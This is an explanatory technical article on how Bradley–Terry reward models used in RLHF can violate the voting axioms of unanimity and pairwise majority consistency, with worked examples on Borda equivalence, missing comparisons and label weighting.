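# Tabular and feature-based reward models: where violations of unanimity and majority come from

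## Reward models, the Bradley–Terry fit and two voting axioms

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would prefer. These numbers are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard step in building chatbots. People compare answers, the reward model is trained to predict their choices, and an optimiser then adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high scores. People often disagree about which answer is better, but each answer gets only one score, so fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote. Voting theory has tests, called axioms, for whether a vote combines opinions sensibly. Reward models can fail two of the best known, unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

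### From comparisons to scores

To collect preference data, a developer takes a prompt, has a language model write two responses, and asks an annotator which is better. Some projects have annotators compare more responses at once. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had them rank between four and nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise labels (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, textbook, current version September 2026).

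To get from labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952. Give each response $a$ a positive strength $p_a$, and suppose that $a$ beats $b$ with probability $p_a/(p_a+p_b)$. Writing $p_a = e^{r_a}$ turns strengths into scores that can take any value:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

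The logistic function $\sigma$ equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal, about 0.73 when $a$ leads by 1, and about 0.88 when it leads by 2. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

The Bradley–Terry fit consists of the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If $n_{a \succ b}$ is the number of times someone preferred $a$ to $b$, the log-likelihood is

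$$\log L(r) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b} \, \log \sigma(r_a - r_b),$$

and training software minimises the same quantity with its sign reversed, the loss. Each label adds $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ to that loss. This is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ when the scores tie, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead.

Suppose ten annotators compare $a$ with $b$, and seven prefer $a$. Let $\delta = r_a - r_b$ be the reward gap. The log-likelihood is $7\log\sigma(\delta) + 3\log\sigma(-\delta)$, and its slope is $7 - 10\,\sigma(\delta)$, which is zero when $\sigma(\delta) = 0.7$. The best gap is therefore $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$. The loss (the negative log-likelihood) is 6.93 with no gap, 6.11 at the best gap and 7.27 at a gap of 2, so a gap of 2 fits these labels worse than no gap. The three dissenting labels keep the best gap finite. If all ten annotators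 had preferred $a$, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. In practice, training ends long before the gap becomes extreme (Lambert gives a single pass over the data as the most common practice).

### Free scores and feature maps

The calculation above treated $r_a$ and $r_b$ as numbers that the fit could change independently. This kind of model is a table with a separate score for each response. It is convenient for analysis but useless for training a chatbot, because the chatbot will produce responses that nobody has compared, and the table has no scores for them.

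Working reward models compute the score from the text instead. In the design that Lambert describes as the most common, a language model processes the prompt and the response and arrives at an internal vector, a list of numbers, at the last token. A small final layer, the "head", then turns that vector into one number:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h(x,y)$ the vector, and $w$ a list of weights. The constant $b$ is the same for every response and cancels out of every gap. The rule that produces $h$ is a feature map, and the entries of $h$ are the response's features. When the map stays fixed and the head is a plain weighted sum, the result is a linear reward, $r_\theta(a) = \theta \cdot x_a$, with $x_a$ for the features of response $a$ and the same weights $\theta$ for all responses.

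Some projects keep the feature map fixed, while others train it. The reward models in *CRISP* (2026), a paper on cultural propriety, use Alibaba's Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and a linear head, and training changes both the language model and the head. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) suggests that after such training, the feature vector itself can be read as a representation of preferences. *OR Else* (2026) instead takes 2,048 features from a frozen Llama language model and trains only a head of about one million parameters on 8,000 preference pairs. That head has a hidden layer, so the reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Neither design is a linear reward in the strict sense, because the features in *CRISP* change during training and the head in *OR Else* is nonlinear. Most of the theory concerns the linear case, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues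 (2026), in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call "an analytically convenient special case" of what developers do.

A feature-based model can score new responses because all its scores depend on the same weights, but this also limits the rankings it can produce. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give the smallest example in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Three responses have a single feature each, with values $x_a = 0$, $x_b = 1$ and $x_c = 2$. A positive weight ranks them $c, b, a$ and a negative weight ranks them $a, b, c$. A linear reward cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings, whatever the data. A ranking is realizable if some reward in the chosen class produces it. Nasipuri and colleagues also study a hybrid that adds a small correction for each response to the linear reward, $r(a) = \theta \cdot x_a + \varepsilon_a$.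 The corrections make every ranking realizable, but each response needs its own, as in a tabular model, so only the linear part can score an unseen response.

### Voters and the two axioms

The Bradley–Terry fit can be interpreted as estimating a true quality gap between $a$ and $b$ that annotators perceive with noise. On this reading, the three dissenters in the ten-annotator example made a mistake. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) object in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that people can disagree about AI behaviour because they hold different values, in which case there is no common truth to estimate. They instead treat annotators as voters and ask whether the scores respect what the voters agree on.

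*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) counts written principles as voters, as well as people, to cover methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI. For example, "be helpful" gives one ranking of the responses and "be harmless" gives another. The full list of the voters' rankings is called a profile. Here is one with three voters and three responses.

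| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | c | a | b |
| 3 | a | c | b |

Unanimity, which economists call Pareto optimality, requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred response receives the higher reward. All three voters prefer $a$ to $b$, so a reward model that satisfies unanimity has $r_a > r_b$. They agree on no other pair, so $c$ can have any reward. Scores of 2 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 5 for $c$ would satisfy unanimity, even though two of the three voters prefer $a$ to $c$.

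Pairwise majority consistency is more demanding. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward class can express it, the rewards must reproduce it. In the table, $a$ beats $b$ by three votes to none, $a$ beats $c$ by two to one, and $c$ beats $b$ by two to one, so that ranking is $a, c, b$. If these responses lie on the line from the earlier example, no linear reward can place $c$ between $a$ and $b$, so the axiom does not apply. It also does not apply when no ranking agrees with every majority. For example, if three voters rank the responses $a, b, c$; $b, c, a$; and $c, a, b$ respectively, majorities prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even though each voter is consistent.

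The definitions in the literature differ in two places. First, Ge and colleagues' majority axiom includes an exemption for rankings that the class cannot express, while Nasipuri and colleagues leave it out, which is why they need their corrections. Nobody includes this exemption for unanimity. Ge and colleagues do not need it there because they assume that every voter's own ranking is realizable, so copying any single voter would satisfy the axiom. Second, Hollender and Kraiczy state both axioms in terms of the comparisons that voters actually made, rather than a profile of complete rankings. The two versions differ when data are missing, because voters may agree about a pair that none of them judged.

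### How much the axioms should count

Almost everyone accepts unanimity. Ge and colleagues describe it as a basic requirement and point out that every standard voting method satisfies it in the classical setting, where any ranking is a possible outcome. No trade-off between voters can justify violating it, because no voter prefers the other option. If the voters are Hollender and Kraiczy's principles, a violation means that response B gets a higher reward than response A even though A is more helpful, more honest and more harmless.

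Hollender and Kraiczy grant that the axiom seldom applies with hundreds of annotators, because hardly any pair is unanimous, and they think it is more relevant to a short list of principles than to a crowd. Halpern and colleagues value it as a minimum requirement. If a method overrides unanimous agreement, there is little reason to trust it when agreement is weaker. That seems right even where unanimous pairs are rare.

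Majority consistency does not have the same standing as unanimity, since some respected voting rules satisfy it and others do not. An example with five voters shows why. Suppose three voters rank the responses $a, b, c$ and the other two rank them $b, c, a$. A majority prefers $a$ to $b$ and to $c$, and everybody prefers $b$ to $c$, so the axiom requires the ranking $a, b, c$. Another rule ranks responses by the total number of comparisons they win over all opponents and voters. Response $b$ wins seven, $a$ wins six and $c$ wins two, so this rule puts $b$ first and violates the axiom.

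This count is the Borda score, and the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by it when scores are free and the comparisons are complete. Its defenders would say that $b$ is the better choice here, since nobody ranks it last and two voters in five rank $a$ last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over head-to-head victories, but also report the classic complaint that it can reward blandness at the expense of responses that some people love and others hate. A majoritarian would add that $a$ is the first choice of three voters in five, so $a$ must come first even under a much weaker condition, which only requires ranking a majority's shared favourite first. The disagreement is about what counts as a fair compromise, which cannot be settled mathematically. A reward model that violates majority consistency may just be applying a different, defensible rule,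 but there is no similar defence for reversing a unanimous preference.

Small reversals can also matter. In the idealised version of RLHF that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher rewards, and then rescales. If two responses were equally likely before training and the wrong one has a reward 0.1 higher, then at $\beta = 20$ it ends up $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the one that everybody prefers. A reward model that satisfies both axioms can still lead to a chatbot that people dislike, because the axioms concern only the scores.

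### Four things that can vary

A slightly more general form of the loss brings out the choices behind any reward model. Replace the logarithm by a penalty function $\ell$ and minimise

$$\sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b} \; \ell(r_b - r_a)$$

over all rewards $r$ in some class. With $\ell(t) = \log(1+e^t)$ this is the Bradley–Terry fit.

The first choice is the class of reward functions to fit. It may contain every table of freely chosen scores, only the linear functions of a given feature map, polynomials in those features, or the functions a neural network of a certain size can compute.

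The fit also depends on which pairs enter the sum. Nine responses to one prompt make 36 pairs, and an annotator can cover them all by ranking the responses. A thousand responses make 499,500 pairs, and real datasets cover a tiny part of what a chatbot might write.

The counts $n_{a \succ b}$ depend on how often each pair comes up, and engineers also adjust them. The InstructGPT team averaged the pairs from each prompt so that a prompt with 36 pairs would not outweigh one with 6. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. A vote of seven to three then counts as a win for $a$, and the three dissenting votes that kept the gap at 0.85 disappear from the data.

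The final choice to make is the penalty $\ell$. A hinge loss, $\ell(t) = \max(0, 1+t)$, is zero once the preferred response's reward is at least 1 higher than the other's, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps decreasing as the gap grows.

Suppose a fitted reward model scores $b$ above $a$ although every voter prefers $a$. There may be no reward in the class that satisfies all the unanimous preferences, or there may be one, but minimising the loss led to a different reward. The voters may also never have compared $a$ with $b$ directly, or may have compared other pairs so much more often that those pairs decided the fit. These problems need very different remedies, because new features will not supply a missing comparison and more labels will not help if the class cannot express the unanimous preferences. Experiments or mathematical analysis can identify which of the four choices is responsible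 for a given failure by changing one while the other three stay fixed.

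## Free scores with every pair compared

The Bradley–Terry fit is easiest to analyse when each response has its own free score and each voter ranks all the responses, because every pair is then compared equally often, as in a round-robin tournament. Under these conditions the fit never reverses a unanimous preference but can still overrule a majority, and both facts follow from one equation.

### Actual wins and expected wins

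Suppose the score $r_a$ changes while all the other scores stay fixed. The slope of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, so each win of $a$ over $b$ adds $1-\sigma(r_a-r_b)$ to the slope of the log-likelihood, and each loss to $b$ subtracts $\sigma(r_a-r_b)$. If $N_{ab}$ is the number of comparisons between $a$ and $b$, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial r_a}=\sum_{b\neq a}\bigl[\,n_{a\succ b}-N_{ab}\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)\,\bigr].$$

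At the best scores, every response's slope is zero. Writing $W_a$ for the total wins of $a$ over all opponents and voters, this gives

$$W_a=\sum_{b\neq a}N_{ab}\,\sigma(r_a-r_b).$$

The right-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted probabilities predict for $a$. In sporting terms, the rule is that each team's expected wins must equal its observed wins (Butler and Whelan, 2000, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*).

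The rule applies to total wins, and predictions for individual pairs can still be far from the actual results. In the earlier example, three voters rank the responses $a, b, c$ and two rank them $b, c, a$. With $r_a$ set to 0, the fit gives $r_b \approx 0.31$ and $r_c \approx -1.24$. The table lists each response's actual wins, with the predicted wins in brackets.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total |
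|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 (2.12) | 3 (3.88) | 6 (6) |
| b | 2 (2.88) | – | 5 (4.12) | 7 (7) |
| c | 2 (1.12) | 0 (0.88) | – | 2 (2) |

Sixty percent of voters prefer $a$ to $b$, but the fitted model predicts that $a$ beats $b$ in only 42% of their comparisons. It makes up the difference by predicting too many wins for $a$ over $c$.

The win-matching equation usually has no closed-form solution. Ernst Zermelo, who devised the model for chess players in the 1920s, solved it by starting from any positive strengths $p_a = e^{r_a}$ and repeatedly replacing each one with $W_a \big/ \sum_b \frac{N_{ab}}{p_a+p_b}$ until the strengths stop changing. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) gives a variant that reaches the same scores, in some cases more than a hundred times faster.

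Rearranging the log-likelihood explains why only the totals matter:

$$\log L=\sum_a W_a\,r_a-\sum_{\text{pairs}}N_{ab}\,\log\bigl(e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}\bigr).$$

The second sum depends on how often each pair met, not on who won. Once those counts are fixed, the voters' preferences affect the fit only through the total wins. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits Bühlmann and Huber (1963) with the converse. If the probability of a win depends only on the two strengths, and the win totals contain all the information about those strengths, the model must be Bradley–Terry.

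### More wins, higher score

In a complete round-robin, $N_{ab}$ is the same number $N$ for every pair. Add $N/2$ to both sides of the equation, which is the number of wins the model would predict for $a$ in $N$ comparisons with itself. The sum then covers all $m$ responses:

$$W_a+\frac N2=N\,G(r_a),\qquad G(t)=\sum_{c}\sigma(t-r_c).$$

The function $G$ is the same for every response, and it increases with $t$ because each of its terms does. So $r_a > r_b$ exactly when $W_a > W_b$, and responses with equal total wins get equal scores. If some pairs were compared more often than others, each response would have its own version of $G$, and the argument would fail.

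The same reasoning covers a common variation. An L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r_a^2$ to the loss, with $\lambda>0$, which discourages large scores. The condition for the best scores becomes

$$W_a+\frac N2=N\,G(r_a)+\lambda\,r_a.$$

The right-hand side is still one increasing function shared by all responses, so the gaps shrink but the order does not change. With $\lambda=1$, $b$'s lead over $a$ in the five-voter example falls from 0.31 to 0.22, and $a$'s lead over $c$ falls from 1.24 to 0.90. Keeping the same order depends on the scores being free and having the same penalty.

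Stopping training early does not disturb the order either. If gradient ascent starts with all scores equal, the first step moves each score in proportion to how far its response's wins are above or below the average, which puts the scores in the right order. If two responses with different win totals later had equal scores, the next step would separate them in the right direction, and with small enough steps their scores never become equal.

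### The link with Borda

A response's total wins are its Borda score, so by the theorem, the fit agrees with the Borda rule whenever the rankings are complete. Voting theorists usually give a response $m-1$ points for each ranking that places it first, $m-2$ for each that places it second, and so on down to zero for last place, so it gets one point for every response ranked below it.

Zermelo showed in 1929 that the strengths his method assigns rank the players of a round-robin by their results. *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments*, a later note in *Management Science*, describes a general class of competition models that all lead to ranking by number of victories. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009, *Social Choice and Welfare*) examines the connection with voting.

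The result reached AI research through Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, although they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar earlier results. They study feedback with "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and complete freedom in choosing the scores. Each response then has a fixed probability of beating each other response, and the fit orders responses by the average of these probabilities. The proof includes the L2 penalty. (The last line of the printed version has its inequality signs the wrong way round, but the argument holds once they are corrected.)

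They also tested the prediction on artificial data, with the numbers from 0 to 1 as the alternatives. Every judge valued a number below 0.8 at face value. From 0.8 upwards, half the judgements valued a number at twice its size and the other half at zero, so its average value was still the number itself. But the Borda count ranks 0.9 level with 0.4, because each wins half of its comparisons when ties count as half a win. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average values.

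The equivalence also means that reward models share Borda's known weaknesses. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the five-voter example, the three voters who rank the responses $a, b, c$ get their second choice as the winner. If two of them falsely rank $b$ last, the totals become 6 for $a$, 5 for $b$ and 4 for $c$, and their favourite wins.

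### Unanimous preferences

Suppose every voter ranks $a$ above $b$. Rankings are transitive, so in each voter's ranking $a$ beats every response that $b$ beats. It also beats $b$ itself, so each voter gives $a$ at least one more win than $b$. Summing over the $N$ voters gives $W_a \ge W_b+N$, and therefore $r_a>r_b$. This proves unanimity for any number of responses, however much the voters disagree about everything else.

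The proof also gives a lower bound on the gap $r_a-r_b$. Since $W_a-W_b\ge N$, the function $G$ must rise by at least 1 between $r_b$ and $r_a$. The logistic function has slope at most 1/4, so $G$, a sum of $m$ such functions, has slope at most $m/4$. Without a penalty, the gap is therefore at least $4/m$.

That is 0.44 for nine responses but only 0.004 for a thousand, and gaps this small do occur. Suppose two voters rank a thousand responses in opposite orders, except that both place $a$ immediately above $b$. Their views cancel for the other 998 responses, which all tie, and $a$ scores about 0.004 higher than $b$. The order is guaranteed at the exact optimum, but a small error in the fit could reverse it.

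### When the scores are infinite

The argument so far assumes that the best scores exist, which requires a chain of wins from each response to every other. Butler and Whelan give an equivalent condition, proved by Ford in 1957, that the responses cannot be divided into two groups where one group won every comparison with the other. If they can be, raising all the winning group's scores together always improves the likelihood, so no finite scores maximize it.

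A unanimous preference does not by itself cause this problem. In the earlier three-voter profile, with rankings $a, b, c$; $c, a, b$; and $a, c, b$, everyone prefers $a$ to $b$. But one voter prefers $b$ to $c$ and another prefers $c$ to $a$, so a chain of wins leads from $b$ back to $a$. This keeps the fitted gap between $a$ and $b$ finite, at about 2.29, and the model predicts that $a$ beats $b$ 91% of the time, although $a$ won every recorded comparison with $b$. If the second voter leaves, $a$ wins every comparison and its score rises without limit, while $b$ and $c$ tie with one win each.

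For the general case, Butler and Whelan classify pairs of responses by the chains of wins between them. If chains run both ways, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs only from $a$ to $b$, the fitted probability that $a$ wins is 1. If no chain runs in either direction, the data do not determine the probability. A complete round-robin rules out this last case, because one of the two responses must have won at least one direct comparison.

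Even when scores diverge, their order matches the order by total wins. Suppose an upper group of responses won every comparison with a lower group of $k$ responses. Each member of the upper group has at least $Nk$ wins and each member of the lower group has at most $N(k-1)$, so the totals also place the upper group first. The comparisons within each group form a smaller complete round-robin, so the earlier proof applies there. The L2 penalty keeps every score finite and leaves the order unchanged.

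### Labels pooled from different people

The unanimity proof compares $a$ and $b$ within each voter's ranking, so it requires every voter to have judged all the pairs consistently, as well as equal counts for every pair. It therefore doesn't apply when six annotators judge one pair each and a developer pools their labels.

| Annotator | Full ranking | Pair judged | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a and b | a |
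| 2 | a, b, c, d | b and c | b |
| 3 | a, b, c, d | b and d | b |
| 4 | c, a, b, d | a and c | c |
| 5 | d, a, b, c | a and d | d |
| 6 | c, d, a, b | c and d | c |

The six labels cover every pair exactly once, so the total-wins theorem applies. Responses $b$ and $c$ have two wins each, and $a$ and $d$ have one each, so the fit scores $b$ higher than $a$ by $\ln 3\approx 1.10$. It predicts that $a$ beats $b$ only a quarter of the time, although $a$ won their only comparison.

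The cycle in the labels, where $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $c$ beats $a$, comes from pooling different annotators' labels rather than from any annotator's inconsistency. Each annotator in the table has a transitive ranking, and all six rank $a$ above $b$. Annotators 2 and 3 gave $b$ its two wins, and both would have given $a$ the same wins if the developer had asked them. But the annotators who compared $a$ with $c$ and $d$ happened to prefer those responses to $a$.

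If all six had judged every pair, $a$ would have 14 wins, $c$ 9, $b$ 8 and $d$ 5. $a$ would lead $b$ by six wins, one for each annotator, as the proof requires. More labels would help even without complete rankings. If many randomly chosen annotators judged each pair, the proportions would approach those of the full rankings, the situation Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse. With a single label per pair, the outcome can depend on which annotator is chosen.

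### Why majorities can lose

Majority consistency fails even with complete rankings and free scores. In the five-voter example, the axiom requires the ranking $a, b, c$, but the totals of 6, 7 and 2 put $b$ first.

A different way of turning totals into scores would not help. In another group of five voters, two rank the responses $a, b, c$, two rank them $b, a, c$, and one ranks them $c, b, a$. The totals are still 6, 7 and 2, so the Bradley–Terry scores are the same as for the first group. But three of the five voters in the new group prefer $b$ to $a$, and the majority ranking is $b, a, c$. The axiom requires $a$ to come first for one group and $b$ for the other, so no method that uses only total wins can satisfy it for both.

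*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five-voter profile, with colours as the options, and calls the result counterintuitive. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a variant that adds how much people value each response. In it, $a$ wins 60% of its comparisons with $b$ and 60% with $c$, while $b$ wins 90% of its comparisons with $c$. The average values are 6 for $a$, 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$. Response $a$ has both the majorities and the highest average value, but the fit still scores $b$ highest because $b$ beats $c$ much more often than $a$ does.

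This failure occurs even though every pair in the five-voter example is compared five times, so missing or uneven data can't explain it. Ge and colleagues report that Noothigattu and colleagues had earlier proved unanimity for unrestricted Bradley–Terry rewards and found violations of majority consistency, but that those violations depended on comparing some pairs more often than others.

### One label per pair

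Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that reward models nevertheless satisfy majority consistency on the data that developers usually have. They say that in practice at most one person labels each comparison, so every pair has a vote of one to nil and the fit has no larger and smaller margins to trade against each other. Under this assumption, and even when the labels contain cycles, they claim both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, which requires any Condorcet winner (a response that beats every other response by majority) to get the highest score.

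When every pair has exactly one label, both claims follow from the total-wins theorem. If some ranking agrees with all the labels, its first response has $m-1$ wins, its second has $m-2$, and so on down to zero, so ordering by wins reproduces the ranking. A Condorcet winner has $m-1$ wins, and every other response lost to it and so has at most $m-2$. In both cases some group of responses won every comparison with the rest, so the unpenalised scores diverge, but their order is right. Xiao and colleagues describe this as an implicit use of the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of opponents they beat by majority. With one label per pair, that number is the response's total wins.

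The pooled example meets Xiao and colleagues' assumption, but its reversal of $a$ and $b$ does not contradict their result. The labels contain a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. No response won all three of its comparisons, so there is also no Condorcet winner. The fit therefore satisfies both axioms trivially. It violates unanimity, but Xiao and colleagues do not claim unanimity for single labels. They define it in terms of the recorded comparisons, so with one label per pair, every label counts as a unanimous preference. Satisfying it would require $r_a>r_b>r_c>r_a$, which is impossible.

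Their result is also about majorities among the labels, which can differ from majorities among the voters. Suppose that the developer in the five-voter example collects one label per pair, each from an independently chosen voter. The label for $b$ against $c$ always favours $b$, and each of the other two favours $a$ with probability 0.6. The labels then produce the voters' majority ranking $a, b, c$ only 36% of the time. They put $b$ alone in first place 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% they form a cycle in which all three responses tie. The fit satisfies majority consistency with respect to the labels in all of these cases, including the 40% in which it ranks $b$ above $a$ although three of the five voters prefer $a$.

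Xiao and colleagues use the result to explain why RLHF works well despite violating so many axioms, but this seems too strong. Where a prompt has two responses and one label, the axiom only requires the fit to reproduce that label. With many responses, the majority preferences will often contain a cycle, and then the axiom requires nothing. Xiao and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that with just three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The guarantee for Condorcet winners is more useful, since a response can beat all the others even when the others form a cycle.

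Their proposed change to training is more persuasive. It reduces the votes on each pair to a single majority label, as many developers already do. In the five-voter example, the labels become $a$ over $b$, $a$ over $c$ and $b$ over $c$, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ have 2, 1 and 0 wins, and the fit returns the majority ranking.

With free scores and complete rankings from an odd number of voters, this change also preserves unanimity. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then everyone who prefers $b$ to some third response also prefers $a$ to it. So $a$ has a majority over every third response that $b$ has a majority over, and it also beats $b$, so it again has more wins. Both axioms then hold, although the fit ignores the size of each majority.

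## Free scores with some pairs left uncompared

The proof that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins requires every pair to be compared equally often, which is seldom true of real preference data. If the scores are free but some comparisons are missing, the win-matching equation still holds, but each response's expected wins depend on its own set of opponents. Six wins in ten comparisons imply a higher score against strong opponents than against weak ones, and, against equally strong opponents, six wins in eight imply a higher score than six in twenty. The order of $a$ and $b$ can therefore depend on comparisons that involve neither, and this dependence alone can reverse a unanimous preference.

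### Three pairs out of six

Suppose three voters rank four responses and all prefer $a$ to $b$. The developer asks each voter about only three of the six pairs.

| Voter | Full ranking | a or c? | c or d? | d or b? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, d, c | a | d | b |
| 2 | d, c, a, b | c | d | d |
| 3 | c, a, b, d | c | c | b |

A comparison graph links two responses if someone has compared them. Here the graph is a path from $a$ through $c$ and $d$ to $b$, and in each linked pair the response nearer to $b$ wins by two votes to one.

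*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) proves a result that lets us solve this case by hand. If a response has only one opponent, and each has beaten the other at least once, the fit sets the gap between their scores so that the predicted win rate equals the observed one. Response $a$ was compared only with $c$ and lost to it two to one, so $r_c-r_a=\ln 2$. The same reasoning along the path gives $r_d-r_c=\ln 2$ and $r_b-r_d=\ln 2$. Response $b$ therefore scores $3\ln 2\approx 2.08$ above $a$, and the model predicts that $b$ beats $a$ with probability 8/9, although all three voters prefer $a$.

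The order of the scores no longer matches total wins either. Responses $c$ and $d$ have three wins each, $b$ has two and $a$ has one, but $b$ has the highest score. The training loss doesn't reveal this mismatch. The fitted probability on every link is exactly the observed two thirds, so no other scores could fit the nine labels better.

This extrapolation would be sound if the voters were all noisy observers of one true set of strengths. But these voters disagree, and their majorities form a cycle in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $d$, $d$ beats $c$, and $c$ beats $a$. The path is that cycle without its only unanimous link.

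A path with a single intermediate response $x$ could not put $b$ above $a$ if every voter judged both links. A voter who prefers $a$ to $b$ cannot prefer both $x$ to $a$ and $b$ to $x$, so the shares of voters with these two preferences add up to at most one. The two score gaps then add up to zero or less. With three links, the three shares can add up to two, as they do here.

Fitting the labels differently would not solve the problem. Suppose the three voters' rankings were instead $b, d, a, c$; $d, b, c, a$; and $b, c, d, a$. Each voter would give the same three labels as before, but now all three prefer $b$ to $a$. Even a method that tracks who gave which label cannot distinguish the two groups, so it must violate unanimity for at least one of them. More comparisons are needed to settle which response should come first.

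If every voter judges all six pairs, the total wins are 6 for $a$, 5 for $c$, 4 for $d$ and 3 for $b$. Unanimity holds again, and $a$ scores about 1.06 higher than $b$. This lead depends on the direct comparison between $a$ and $b$. If the developer leaves out only that pair, both responses have three wins against the same opponents, so their scores tie.

### Adding the unanimous pair

Now suppose the developer keeps the three pairs on the path and adds $a$–$b$, for which all three labels favour $a$. With three labels on each of the four pairs, $a$ leads by about 1.07. But this depends on how many labels the other pairs have. Let $n$ be the number of labels on each link of the path, still split two to one, and let $g$ be the gap on each link in $b$'s favour. The three gaps are equal by symmetry, so $b$ leads $a$ by $3g$, and the win-matching equation for $b$ becomes

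$$n\left(\tfrac23-\sigma(g)\right)=3\,\sigma(3g).$$

The left-hand side is how many more wins $b$ has over $d$ than the model predicts. The right-hand side is the number of wins over $a$ that the model predicts for $b$, none of which happened.

| Labels on each path link | Labels on a–b | Score of b minus score of a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −1.07 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 3 | 1.11 |
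| 300 | 3 | 1.96 |

At nine labels per link, every response has won half of its comparisons (6 of 12 for $a$ and $b$, 9 of 18 for $c$ and $d$), so all four tie. With more than nine, $b$ leads again, and its lead approaches the 2.08 of the original path.

Data like this could easily arise. Suppose there are thirty voters, ten with each of the three rankings. All thirty judge the path links, but only one voter of each type compares $a$ with $b$. All thirty prefer $a$ to $b$, and the three who compared them said so, yet $b$ scores 1.11 higher.

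More direct labels would help. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that adding a label for $a$ over $b$ never lowers $a$ or raises $b$ relative to any other response, a property called monotonicity. With thirty labels per link, putting $a$ ahead takes more than ten unanimous labels for $a$ over $b$.

Unequal label counts can cause the same failure even when no pair is missing. If one voter of each type among the thirty also judges the two remaining pairs, $a$–$d$ and $b$–$c$, all six pairs have labels: thirty on each path link and three on each of the others. The vote shares on every pair match those of the full rankings, but response $b$ still leads $a$ by about 0.74.

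They are easier to repair, though. If the developer divides each pair's counts by its number of labels, every pair has the same weight, and in this example $a$ regains its lead of 1.06. But three labels then count for as much as thirty, so a pair with few labels can add a lot of noise. Reweighting cannot help with a pair that has no labels.

Comparing the unanimous pair as often as the others is not always enough either. If we replace $c$ with four responses $c_1,\dots,c_4$ and $d$ with $d_1,\dots,d_4$, keeping each group together in every voter's ranking, there are four separate paths from $a$ to $b$. When each voter judges every link once and also judges $a$ against $b$, each of the 13 compared pairs has three labels, but $b$ still scores 0.29 higher than $a$. If the voters had also compared the other 32 pairs, $a$ would have scored higher.

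### A unanimity axiom for counts

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted an axiom for datasets that record only how often each response beat each of the others. Systems already in use or under development motivated them. For one of these, a method for prioritising kidney patients, the developers pooled online workers' choices and fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to them.

The paper first considers requiring $r_a\ge r_b$ whenever $a$ has beaten $b$ and never lost to it, but rejects this rule as too strict. Suppose $a$ beat $b$ a hundred times, $b$ beat $c$ once and $c$ beat $a$ once. The rule would force all three scores to be equal, though $a$ plainly deserves a higher score than $b$. The Bradley–Terry fit places $a$ about 4.69 above $b$, with $c$ halfway between them, which contradicts both of the labels involving $c$.

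Their actual definition of Pareto efficiency also takes account of how $a$ and $b$ did against everyone else. It applies if

$$n_{a\succ b}>n_{b\succ a}$$

and, for every other response $x$,

$$n_{a\succ x}>n_{b\succ x}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{x\succ a}<n_{x\succ b}.$$

In that case Noothigattu and colleagues require $r_a\ge r_b$ in every set of scores that maximises the likelihood.

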